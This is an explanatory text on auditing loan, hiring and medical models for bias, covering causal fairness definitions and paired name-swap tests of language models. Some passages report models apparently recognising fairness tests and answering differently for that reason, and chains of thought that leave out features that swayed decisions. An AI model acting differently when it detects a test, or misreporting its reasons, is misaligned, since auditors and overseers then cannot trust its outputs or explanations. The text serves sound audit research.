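The denominators are the share of the minority that the lender refuses and the share of the majority that it approves.

LEWIS scores include a feature's influence through proxies, which many importance measures miss. In simulated credit data, age and sex affected the decision only through account status and savings. Two standard tools gave age and sex scores close to zero, whereas the LEWIS scores were close to the true ones.

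Galhotra and colleagues note that a model is counterfactually fair if both scores are zero. This holds for the true scores, but the formulas above also give zero whenever approval rates are equal, even if half the applicants would gain from a change of group and the other half would lose. The monotonicity assumption rules out this case. In the simulations, estimates stayed within 5 percent of the true scores when violations of monotonicity were moderate.

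### If the causal graph is wrong

The table shows the two scores for applicants who earn $58,000 under four explanations of why people live where they do. All four explanations fit the lender's data perfectly.

| What would happen to people's addresses if their group changed | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| As few people as possible would live somewhere else | 86% | 67% |
| A person's address as a majority member is unrelated to their address as a minority member | 90% | 70% |
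| As many people as possible would live somewhere else | 100% | 78% |
| Nothing, because people born in the city live in the north and newcomers in the south, whatever their group | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, 90 percent of the majority and 30 percent of the minority were born in the city. An auditor who drew an arrow from group to postcode would wrongly tell P that she had probably lost the loan because of her group. An auditor who left out an arrow that belongs there would make the opposite error and pass the model.

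Recording applicants' birthplaces would show whether the last account is correct, but no data could decide among the first three, since nobody can observe where the same person would live as a member of each group. Kusner and colleagues accept that such assumptions are generally unfalsifiable, even with experiments on every variable, and call them conjectures. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that even after the acceptable routes are specified, statistics on the attribute, features and outcomes cannot in general show whether the attribute influences a predictor through the others. Popoola and Sheppard extend the point to explanation-based audits, which also cannot establish fairness from observed data without causal assumptions.

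A careful auditor would therefore repeat the calculation under every graph that people who know the city find plausible, and report the range. Here the answer to P is "between 86 and 100 percent if your group affected where you live, and zero if it did not".

### Audits that need no causal graph

In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) measure how much a model's accuracy depends on information about group membership, whichever features carry it. They alter the other features as little as possible until none of them predicts group membership, then run the unchanged model on the altered data. The fall in accuracy is the *indirect influence* of group membership.

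For a categorical feature such as postcode, the method moves both groups to the median share, which for two groups is halfway between their original shares. It would put 60 percent of each group in the north by relabeling 30 of every 100 majority applicants as southern and 30 of every 100 minority applicants as northern. For a numeric feature such as income, it gives the same value to people who hold the same rank within their own groups. The auditor needs a dataset with group labels and true outcomes, and must be able to run the model.

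Accuracy is a poor measure of reliance, though. Suppose the two groups are the same size and everyone who earns $58,000 is equally likely to repay. Relabeling the postcodes then changes 30 percent of the decisions at that income but leaves expected accuracy unchanged, so the measured influence is zero. Counting changed decisions avoids this problem. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that working on one feature at a time may not remove all the influence, because a combination of features could still reveal group membership. The method also removes group differences in both income and postcode, so its result combines influence that an auditor might accept with influence that she might not.

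*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) pairs each member of one group with a member of the other so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, a procedure called *optimal transport*. Exact matching is too slow for large datasets, so *FlipTest* uses a generative network to approximate it. The *flipset* is everyone whose decision differs from their partner's.

In an example with 100 minority and 100 majority applicants who all earn $58,000, the tool pairs the 30 minority applicants in the north with northern majority applicants. It pairs 60 of the 70 minority applicants in the south with the remaining northern majority applicants, and the other 10 with southern ones. The lender refused those 60 and approved their partners, and no pair differs in the other direction. P's chance of being among the 60 is 60 in 70, the same 86 percent as in the first row of the table,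 because the matching also changes as few addresses as possible. The tool uses no graph, but reading P's partner as "P in the majority" requires the same assumption.

Black and colleagues present the flipset as a starting point and say that a person in it may not be a victim of discrimination. The flipset can also reveal patterns that don't show up in group rates. In one artificial hiring example, the women who did better than their male partners had much longer hair than the women who did worse. The tool lists the features on which the flipset differs most from its partners, which the auditor can then test directly. On the law school data, the tool led to conclusions similar to those from the causal model. As with counterfactual explanations, the choice of distance measure affects who is compared with whom.

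### Is "the same person of another race" a coherent idea?

The fourth row of the table assumed that P could join the majority and remain a newcomer. Someone else might say that belonging to the majority in that city partly means being born there. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that counterfactual fairness has no definite meaning until someone chooses which imagined worlds to consider and what makes one close to ours. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) reports the 2021 paper's conclusion that the definition may require an "incoherent theory" of social categories, because some categories may not allow this kind of change.

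The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu make a deeper version of the objection. They argue that race and sex are social categories, made up partly of the facts that causal graphs show as their effects. On this view, living in the segregated south is part of what it is to belong to the minority in P's city. An arrow from group to postcode would then wrongly show the relation as causal, and there would be no separate group attribute to switch.

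Kusner and colleagues reply that it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all together. Experiments that randomize the names on job applications change one of them, the race that an employer perceives. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, calls the objection a "zombie" argument and quotes a jibe that many of the statisticians who raised it had worked for a testing company with an interest in the conclusion. The jibe is about motives and doesn't answer the argument. The reply about names is better and works for perceived race, but it does little for P, whose address results from a long history that no experiment could rerun.

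Kilbertus and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty by intervening on proxies such as names or languages spoken at home. An auditor can do the same with postcodes. A northern address is worth three points, and 90 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other have one. Both facts hold under any theory of race. The lender can't use the objection as a defense either, because if a southern address is part of what it means to belong to the minority, a bonus for northern addresses looks more like direct use of group membership.

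### Does counterfactual fairness reduce to equal outcome rates?

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness is basically equivalent to *demographic parity*, which requires the model's outputs to have the same distribution in every group. For a lender, this means equal approval rates. If they are right, an auditor could compare approval rates without using a causal model. They offer a proof in each direction. A counterfactually fair model depends only on background factors, which they assume are independent of group, so its outputs must be independent of group too. In the other direction, they take any model that satisfies demographic parity and define its output as the background factor. By definition, changing a person's group does not change that factor, so the decision stays the same.

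Silva, who co-wrote *Counterfactual Fairness*, objects that calling something a background factor does not make it one. His counterexample is a model that scores people by how far they are from their own group's average, in units of that group's spread. The scores have the same distribution in both groups. But whether a person would keep the same score in the other group depends on how closely a person's results in the two groups would correlate, which cannot be estimated from the data.

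Suppose a lender approves majority applicants born on odd-numbered days and minority applicants born on even-numbered days. About half of each group is approved, yet every decision would reverse if the applicant's group changed but their birthday did not. The lender is counterfactually fair only if we assume that an applicant who changed group would also have been born on a different day. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that equal rates do not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is given in advance. Their result applies when the analyst may build any causal model after seeing the predictor, which an auditor should not be allowed to do.

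Silva accepts the other direction, that counterfactual fairness implies equal approval rates, in the simplest setting but not in general. In the birthplace account, for example, group has no effect on anyone's address, so the lender's model is counterfactually fair with respect to group, even though among people who earn $58,000 it approves 90 percent of the majority and 30 percent of the minority. Unequal rates therefore prove a violation only if group is linked to the factors that influence the decision solely through its effect on them.

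### When a proxy is also a legitimate criterion

The lender may have a reason for the three points. Homes in the north may hold their value better, so the lender loses less when a borrower there defaults. Postcode would then be both a proxy for group and a measure of risk. Most useful features carry some information about group, as Barach's merit features illustrate.

Kilbertus and colleagues call such a feature *resolving* if the auditor accepts the influence of group through it and a *proxy* if she does not, and they state that people choose these labels. A skeptic treats every route from group to the decision as suspect unless a resolving feature justifies it, while a more benevolent auditor accepts every route except those through a named proxy. The two could reach opposite verdicts on an unlabeled feature. Even the Berkeley example depends on a judgment. Kusner and colleagues accept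 the route through choice of department only if the applicant really controlled that choice, which someone who thinks that women were steered away from certain departments would deny.

Evidence can inform the judgment without settling it. The auditor can check whether postcode predicts losses once income is known, whether three points is proportionate to the difference, and whether the value of the applicant's own home would work as well while revealing less about group. But even an accurate prediction may reflect unfair treatment by others. Silva gives the example of a business owner whose customers' prejudice creates a real risk of default that is not the owner's fault. Whether the owner, the bank or the public should bear that risk is a policy question.

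For these reasons an audit report should keep what the auditor measured apart from what she assumed and what somebody decided. For this lender, the entries might read:

| Kind of entry | Entry | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Changing group alone moves no score. | A new version of the model |
| Measurement | A northern postcode adds 3 points and changes the decision for incomes from $57,000 to just under $60,000. | A new version of the model |
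| Measurement | 90% of the majority and 30% of the minority live in the north, a difference of 1.8 points at equal incomes. | New data on applicants |
| Assumption | Group affects where people live, and birthplace does not explain the difference. | Data on birthplace |
| Judgment | The lender's compliance officer accepts postcode as a measure of property risk, for stated reasons. | A court ruling, a regulator's guidance or better evidence on losses |

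If a regulator later rules that lenders may not use postcodes, the measurements remain valid and only the last entry has to change. If the auditor had reported only "no unjustified reliance on group", that line would have to be replaced, and readers couldn't tell whether the auditor had found no effect or had found one and judged it justified.

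## Paired tests of language models and the controls they need

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model, which reads each applicant's letter and answers "approve" or "refuse". An auditor can still submit two versions of a letter and compare the answers, but the result is harder to interpret. The letter has no field for group or sex, so the auditor has to signal them with a cue such as the applicant's name, which may also suggest age, class or region. The model may also give different answers to the same letter, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If it approves P's letter under one name and refuses it under another, the cause could be the group the name suggests, something else about the name, or chance.

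The paired test comes from experiments on employers. In a *correspondence audit*, researchers send out fictitious job applications whose names signal race or gender. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) summarizes Bertrand and Mullainathan's (2004) finding that otherwise identical résumés got more callbacks with white-sounding names than with Black-sounding ones. A language model, unlike an employer, can judge the same résumé repeatedly with no memory of its earlier answers, so an auditor can measure how much of the variation in its answers is chance.

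### Flips in both directions

Suppose the auditor submits 1,000 letters under two names each, one common in the majority group and one in the minority group, and the decision flips in 100 pairs. The auditor cannot tell from this 10 percent flip rate which group the names helped. The model might have approved only the majority version in 70 of those pairs and only the minority version in 30, or the split might be 52 to 48.

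*McNemar's test* checks whether a split is more lopsided than chance would usually produce. It ignores the 900 pairs in which the decisions match. If the names make no difference, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

The statistic is 40²/100 = 16 for the 70 to 30 split and 4²/100 = 0.16 for the 52 to 48 split. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5 percent of the time, 16 or more about 6 times in 100,000, and 0.16 or more about 69 percent of the time. The 70 to 30 split is therefore strong evidence that the names shift decisions toward the majority, by 40 approvals in 1,000, or 4 percentage points. The 52 to 48 split is no evidence of a shift in either direction.

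With few flips, the auditor should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. Even if all four of four flips go in the same direction, the p-value is 0.125, so four flips can never be convincing. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Running six letters thousands of times gives precise results for those six letters but little information about others. Each letter should count once, so the smallest p-value six letters can give in a simple test of direction is 2/64, or 0.031.

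### Measuring the noise floor

A model that relies on names could still produce a 52 to 48 split if the names help the majority in some letters and the minority in others. To check for this, the auditor compares the total flip rate with the *noise floor*, the flip rate when the model receives the same input twice.

| Noise floor | 100 flips, split 70 to 30 | 100 flips, split 52 to 48 |
|---|---|---|
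| 0% | The names change decisions, mostly in the majority's favor. | The names change decisions, but neither group clearly gains. |
| 10% | The names shift decisions toward the majority, though most of the flips may be chance. | The flips give no evidence that the names matter. |

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) call a pattern like the one in the top right cell *symmetric instability*. They had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same when the name changed, but the wording of the evaluations varied slightly more than it did when they used the same name twice. An audit that looks only for a disadvantaged group could miss this.

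Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured the noise floor of models making clinical decisions, meaning how often two runs on the same case disagree. They ran their main model ten times on each of 16 invented cases, and it made six yes-or-no decisions in each run. Ten runs give 45 pairs. If the model sends a patient to intensive care in 3 of the 10 runs, then 3 × 7 = 21 pairs disagree, and the noise floor for that decision is 21/45, or 47 percent.

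Overall, 8.7 percent of the pairs disagreed. The disagreements came from a minority of close cases, and 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision gave the same answer all ten times. The disagreement rate, or noise floor, was 2.2 percent for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent, and neither model size nor vendor predicted it. An auditor therefore has to measure the floor for each decision on the model under audit.

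A flip rate no higher than the floor looks reassuring, but Bellibatlu and colleagues show that it is weak evidence. If the model approves a letter with probability p under one name and q under the other, the expected flip rate is

average of the two noise floors + (q − p)²

where the floor under the first name is 2p(1 − p). Suppose p is 50 percent and q is 60 percent. The floors are 50 and 48 percent, and the expected flip rate is 50 percent, only one point above their average. An auditor would struggle to see that difference. Yet in 1,000 such letters about 300 flips would favor one name and 200 the other, and McNemar's statistic would be 20.

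Measuring the noise floor under only one name can hide a large effect. Suppose the model approves a letter 60 percent of the time under a minority name and 80 percent under a majority name. Two runs with the minority name would give different decisions 48 percent of the time, which is the floor, but one run with each name would give different decisions only 44 percent of the time. The auditor would find fewer flips than expected from noise alone, despite a 20-point gap in approval rates. To find effects that favor one name on some letters and the other name on others, and so cancel out overall, the auditor has to run each letter many times under both names and compare the approval rates letter by letter.

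The auditor can reduce the noise by lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. At a temperature of zero, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer always gave the same answer to the same prompt, but a model they accessed through a commercial service still gave different answers in 2.3 percent of pairs. If the lender runs its model at a higher temperature, an audit at zero tests a different system. If a name raises the chance of approval from 49 to 51 percent at the lender's temperature, it adds only 2 approvals per 100 applications on average, but at zero it would flip the decision every time.

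Auditors can also reduce noise by using the same *seed*, the number that fixes the sequence of random choices, for both versions, but they then have to be careful about what they compare. One of Young and Matthews's models changed its decision on strong opioids in 17.1 percent of pairs when only the seed changed, and in 7.6 percent when only the patient's stated race or sex changed. Comparing those two rates makes patient identity seem to matter less than chance. When both changed, the rate was 18.8 percent, close to the rate for the seed alone.

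### A name is only one cue

A name swap tests whether the model relies on the name, but linking the effect to race takes more evidence because any single name has its own associations. In Young and Matthews's audit, the model gemma3 rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of white men. The audit used two names for white men, and nearly all of the difference came from one of them, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings were on average 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's and 0.010 points higher than those of the second name, Todd Walsh. These differences are small, and Young and Matthews did not test them formally, but an audit that used only Greg Baker could have reported a bias against white men.

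Using more names does not help if names are the wrong kind of cue. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements such as "User is a Black male". The researchers sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, asking for medical, salary or legal advice in cases where race and gender should not affect the answer. The effects of different name lists correlated at about 0.99, but the effects of dialect correlated with those of other cues at only about 0.49.

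The choice of cue often reversed the result. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, the model favored Black users under at least one cue and white users under another, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Gender cues also produced reversals in eight of the nine combinations. An audit with a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the difference 32.4 percent of the time for race and 22.6 percent for gender. These figures measure disagreement rather than error, because the majority may be wrong.

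Part of the explanation is that models often fail to infer race from some cues. When Tonneau and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, both identified explicitly labeled Black users 99 percent of the time. From names associated with Black people, Llama 3.1 did so 5 to 11 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 9 to 36 percent, depending on the list of names. A model whose decisions don't change with such a name might still respond to race if the cue were clearer.

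Conversely, a model can rely on dialect, which is a proxy for race, without inferring the user's race. OLMo 2 never predicted that a user was Black from prompts in African American English, yet its answers to those prompts differed more from its answers to standard English than any other model's did. Translating a prompt between dialects changes its grammar and vocabulary as well as what it suggests about the writer, and the reading level of a prompt predicted the answers in all nine combinations. Applicants who write in African American English get different answers whether or not the model infers their race, so the auditor should report the effect of each cue separately instead of averaging the effects into one figure for race.

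### Placebo edits

A model may be so sensitive that almost any edit changes its output. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models that rank résumés by how closely each résumé's embedding matches the job advertisement's. Changing the first name on a top-five résumé to one associated with another race or sex pushed it out of the top five almost half the time.

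That result does not by itself establish severe discrimination, because swapping one name for another from the same group had a very similar effect. For one model, Mistral's mistral-embed, even replacing line breaks with spaces pushed résumés out of the top five 73 percent of the time. Running the same résumé twice would not have revealed this sensitivity, because a model can score identical inputs identically and still react strongly to trivial edits. Auditors can measure it with a *placebo edit*, which changes something that should not matter and does not signal a different group.

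The placebo results do not rule out bias, because the effect of a name change can still depend on its direction. For mistral-embed, changing a man's name to a woman's removed a résumé from the top five 63 percent of the time, while the opposite change did so 28 percent of the time. General sensitivity to edits alone would not produce this gap.

Placebo edits can also test an explanation of how a bias works. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, studied a search model that compares a document with each word of a query. Across 55,440 name swaps, the average change was 1.44 times as large for words such as "who" and "is" as for words such as "experienced" and "doctor". Edits to numbers and invented strings of letters gave similar ratios, between 1.4 and 1.6, so the pattern may not be a sign of name bias. Kong used only five swaps for each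 kind of edit, so the comparison is rough. An invented string also removes a recognizable name, so it is a poorer placebo than another name from the same group.

### Rating, deciding and ranking

The result can also depend on what the auditor asks the model to do. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 requests for financial help, with names that signaled race and gender. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 and Asian claimants 0.05. When the models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions behind white claimants and Hispanic claimants 0.044, though the interval for Hispanic claimants just included zero. Black claimants placed neither ahead of white claimants nor behind them. The differences are tiny, but an auditor who reported only their direction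 would reach opposite conclusions from the two tasks.

Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the requests were identical except for names that signaled race, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the claimants' circumstances also differed, it rarely did, and the average gap between white claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. Part of that rise may be noise, because the average counts the size of each gap regardless of which group gained, so chance differences add up instead of canceling. The models may also have recognized the identical requests as a test and split the money equally for that reason.

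In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) examined both findings in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each domain they combined 12 invented profiles with 40 names, five for each combination of four races and two sexes. The models rated profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions such as whether to shortlist someone, or ranked four applications, with ties allowed.

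The rankings came in four versions. In the disguised version, the profiles differed in quality, but over many rankings each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. An effect could therefore show up in the averages even though no single ranking looked like a test. The placebo version had the same structure, but all four names came from one group. In separate sessions, the researchers showed the models their earlier prompts and asked what each one was for.

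| Applications in each ranking | All tied | Called a fairness test, from a list of options | Called a fairness test, in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent: one profile, names from four races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| One profile, names from one group, different hobbies or neighborhoods | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised: different profiles, names from four races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
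| Placebo: different profiles, names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models recognized the transparent audits, but that does not explain the ties, because they also tied applicants who differed only in a hobby. Equal ranks are the sensible answer when applications have the same content, so a transparent ranking reveals nothing about how the model treats race when the applications differ. The table also shows that the list of options was misleading. The models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" for 74 percent of the placebo rankings, which did not compare groups. When they answered in their own words, they almost never described the disguised rankings that way.

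Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons across three domains, three tasks and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white ones, and women against men). None was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Without a correction, about two of the 36 would be expected to look significant by chance. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants' in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending, and both uncorrected intervals excluded zero. A small ratings advantage for Black applicants, about half the size of the one Lukk reported, therefore remains plausible. The models shortlisted Black and white applicants at rates that differed by 0.2 percentage points.

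How the audit presented the applications mattered about as much as the names. The applicant listed first ranked 0.11 positions higher on average. This effect was about twice the largest one for race or sex, though Vohra and Ravikiran could not establish from the data which was really larger. Rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points relative to white applicants', but that part of the audit had paired Black names with weaker applications. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points. An auditor should check that every group's names appear equally often with each application and in each position.

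### What a null result rules out

An audit can find no significant difference because there is none or because it had too little data. An *equivalence test* can help distinguish these cases. Before collecting data, the auditor chooses an *equivalence margin*, the largest effect that she will treat as negligible. If the 90 percent confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between minus and plus that margin, she can report that the effect is negligible. If the true effect is larger than the margin, this method will wrongly call it negligible at most 5 percent of the time.

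In the 52 to 48 example, the approval rates differ by 0.4 percentage points, and the interval runs from about −1.2 to 2.0. This interval fits within a margin of 3 points but not 1, so the conclusion depends on the margin chosen. For the 70 to 30 split, the interval runs from 2.4 to 5.6 points, so a lender that chose a margin of 6 could call even that difference negligible. Noise also increases the number of pairs needed to show equivalence. With a flip rate of 10 percent and no real difference, the auditor needs about 8,600 pairs for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence within one point.

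Vohra and Ravikiran set their margins at the sizes of two of Lukk's effects, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions. In all three domains, they could rule out a rating difference between Black and white applicants as large as 0.090 points. Their original ranking data for hiring were too imprecise, so after seeing the result they collected rankings of 12,000 more applications. They could then rule out a penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 positions. For lending and triage, the smallest ranking effects that the audit could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so it could have missed a penalty of the size Lukk found. Where the test succeeded, it showed only that any effect was smaller than Lukk's, and a smaller effect could still be harmful.

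They also checked whether their analysis could find a disparity that they knew was there. They planted disparities of four sizes in the triage rankings, measured in standard deviations:

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger disparities but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The disputed ranking penalty is only about 0.06 standard deviations, so this check gives little reassurance about effects of that size. The check also does not show whether the models picked up what the names were meant to signal, which Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure.

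When Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's requests on their five models, both effects were in the published direction, but neither could be distinguished from zero. The reversal may therefore depend on something about the aid requests. It may also depend on how models have to rank people, since Vohra and Ravikiran explicitly allowed ties and did not test forced rankings.

### An audit of pain treatment

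American doctors treat pain less in minority patients than in white patients, and Young and Matthews tested whether language models do the same. They changed only the patient's race and sex, which they either stated or implied with a name, and compared each version with the version with a white man. Their first study used four models and six cases. The second used 24 configurations of 17 models and added 50 cases written by a clinician.

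None of the second study's 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction across all of them. The evidence on pain ratings is strong, because every difference was equivalent to zero within one point on a 0-to-10 scale. Young and Matthews concede that this margin is generous, but 237 of the 238 differences on the clinician's cases were also within a quarter of a point.

The evidence on opioids is weaker. The first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended a strong opioid. On the clinician's cases, Young and Matthews showed that most differences were within 10 points of zero, but they could not show this for 9 of the 238 comparisons of whether the model offered an opioid, or for 16 of the comparisons on high doses. Including every comparison would require a margin of about 16 points. Few hospitals would call a racial gap of that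 size negligible, so we can conclude only that the audit did not detect a consistent difference in opioid decisions.

Six differences were significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but the correction covered only the comparisons within one model, task and type of cue. All six favored Black patients and came from prompts that stated the patient's race. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning switched on offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men. The effects were weaker when names signaled race, perhaps because training has taught models to be careful when a prompt mentions race. Young and Matthews did not test that explanation.

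Some of the tests gave the models little room to treat patients differently. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. Such a test would find no bias even in a very biased model, so the researchers removed the ratings. In the main audit, 9 of 17 configurations offered the white man an opioid at least 95 percent of the time, so they could hardly offer one more often to anyone else. An auditor should look for cases in which the model's decision could go either way, just as the auditor of the loan model looked for applicants near the threshold.

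The choice of model and settings affected the recommendation far more than the patient's identity did. One model recommended the high dose for the white man in 6 percent of its responses, and another did so in 93 percent. Gemma 3 12B recommended it about 25 percentage points more often through a commercial service than in a compressed copy on the researchers' own computer, although the software and prompt format also differed. Results from auditing one setup may therefore not hold for another. Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic details about an employer to a prompt could bring out hiring bias that a simpler prompt did not.

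### A checklist for the auditor

1. Use several names per group and at least one other kind of cue. Give every group the same applications in the same positions, and report each cue's results separately.
2. Run each version several times, in random order. Report the noise floor for each decision under both versions, along with the number of flips in each direction.
3. Add placebo edits, such as swapping names within a group or changing the spacing, and compare their effects with those of the real cues.
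4. Plant effects of known size, including the smallest one that would matter, and check that the analysis finds them. It also helps to instruct the model to favor one group in a separate run, to confirm that the cue registers.
5. Before collecting data, choose an equivalence margin based on the harm a difference would do, and calculate how many independent cases the test needs.
6. Test the prompt, model version and settings that the organization actually uses, and repeat the audit when any of them changes.

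## Finding influential features that nobody listed and the model does not mention

Suppose the lender's language model treats men and women alike but more readily approves letters written in formal English. Swapping the names in the letters would not reveal this, because a paired test examines only the feature the auditor chose to change. If the applicants' data were in a table, the auditor could test each column in turn, but a letter doesn't come with a list of features, and its tone, its grammar or the mention of a hobby might each affect the decision. The obvious shortcut is to ask the model which features affected its decision.

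### Asking the model what would have changed its decision

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked seven language models for counterfactual explanations of their own predictions. For example, a model that rates a man with a blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease might add that it would have rated him as low risk at 110. They used three small prediction tasks, with two to four features each, and had every model make a prediction for every possible combination of feature values, so they knew where each model's decision boundary lay and which counterfactual was closest.

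The models' answers usually changed the prediction, but they altered far more than necessary. When o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, had to say what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, 46 percent of its answers described the largest house the task allowed. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9 percent of answers made the smallest change that would alter the prediction. When the researchers explicitly asked for the smallest possible change, the models changed too little. On a task about predicting income, the share of answers that changed the prediction fell from 97 to 36 percent.

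In the loan example, an answer of the first kind would be that P would have been approved if she were a majority man earning $100,000. That is true, but it doesn't show which of the three changes mattered. An answer of the second kind might be that another $500 would have been enough, which is false.

In 30 samples of one model's reasoning, Mayne and colleagues found no attempt to predict what the model itself would decide. Instructing the model to make this prediction raised its success rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent. Unstable predictions do not explain the failures, since 91 percent of one model's failed answers still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction task. The reasoning models could also pick the nearest of four cases at least 98 percent of the time, so arithmetic is not the main problem either. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. An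 auditor can check any such answer by submitting the altered case in a new conversation.

### Reasons that leave out what mattered

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text can leave out a feature that influenced the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a loan application from a 55-year-old janitor who reports an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 found the income suspiciously high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved him.

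A difference within a single pair like this could be chance, because the model's temperature setting lets its answers vary. But over 1,490 pairs, the model approved the minority version 6 percentage points more often. The reported p-value implies that the two versions got different decisions in about 150 pairs. The model cited ethnicity as a reason in 1.7 percent of those, or two or three cases.

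A model's stated reasons are still worth reading. Arcuschin and colleagues compared two models built on the same base, one of which had extra training in reasoning. About 100 features significantly affected each model's loan decisions, and each model cited all but three of them. But five of the six uncited features concerned gender, race or ethnicity, which auditors most need to know about.

### An automated search

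Arcuschin and colleagues built software that looks for influential features without a list from the auditor. It needs only a set of applications and the ability to run the model:

1. It sorts the applications into 10 groups of similar texts and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 and lists features that might sway a biased person. It does not see any decisions by the model under test.
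2. For each feature, another language model rewrites applications in two versions, one with the feature and one without it or with its opposite.
3. A third language model rates up to 100 pairs per feature, from 1 to 5, on how well they isolate it. The feature stays only if at least 75 percent of its pairs score 4 or 5.
4. The software drops any feature that the model under test already cites as a reason in more than 30 percent of its answers to the original applications.
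5. It tests the remaining features on 200 applications, then doubles the number at each stage, using McNemar's test.
6. It reports a feature if the effect is significant and the model cites the feature in at most 30 percent of the flipped cases.

The third step removed 235 of 556 features, or 42 percent. Most of these were in hiring, where rewriting a résumé tends to change several things at once. For example, the longer résumés also listed more achievements, and the versions that suggested an older applicant also showed more experience. The removed features may well affect decisions, but this method could not isolate them.

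To correct for the number of tests in the fifth step, the software divides 0.05 by the number of features, which gives 0.0005 for 100. Checking the results at every stage creates further chances for a false alarm, so the threshold is stricter early on:

threshold = 2 × (1 − Φ(z/√t))

Here t is the share of applications used so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the cutoff that corresponds to the final threshold. With 100 features and half of the applications used, a result needs a p-value below about one in a million to count as significant. The software also stops testing a feature once its chance of reaching significance drops below 1 percent. Together these rules save about a third of the cost of testing everything in full.

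### What the search found

The researchers tested seven models on three tasks: choosing job applicants to interview, approving loans and admitting students to a university. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The table shows how many models had an uncited effect and the range of effect sizes in percentage points. A dash means the search reported no such effect.

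| Version the models favored | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 |
| Minority religion | – | 1 model, 3.7 | – |
| Speaks Spanish | 1 model, 4.0 | – | – |
| Flawless English | – | 3 models, 2.1–4.8 | – |
| Formal writing | – | 2 models, 3.3–4.4 | – |

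Every gender effect favored women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favored minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for the opposite bias, but they have no direct evidence for this. The hiring task used only one job, in software engineering, so it cannot show whether the preference for women extends to other occupations.

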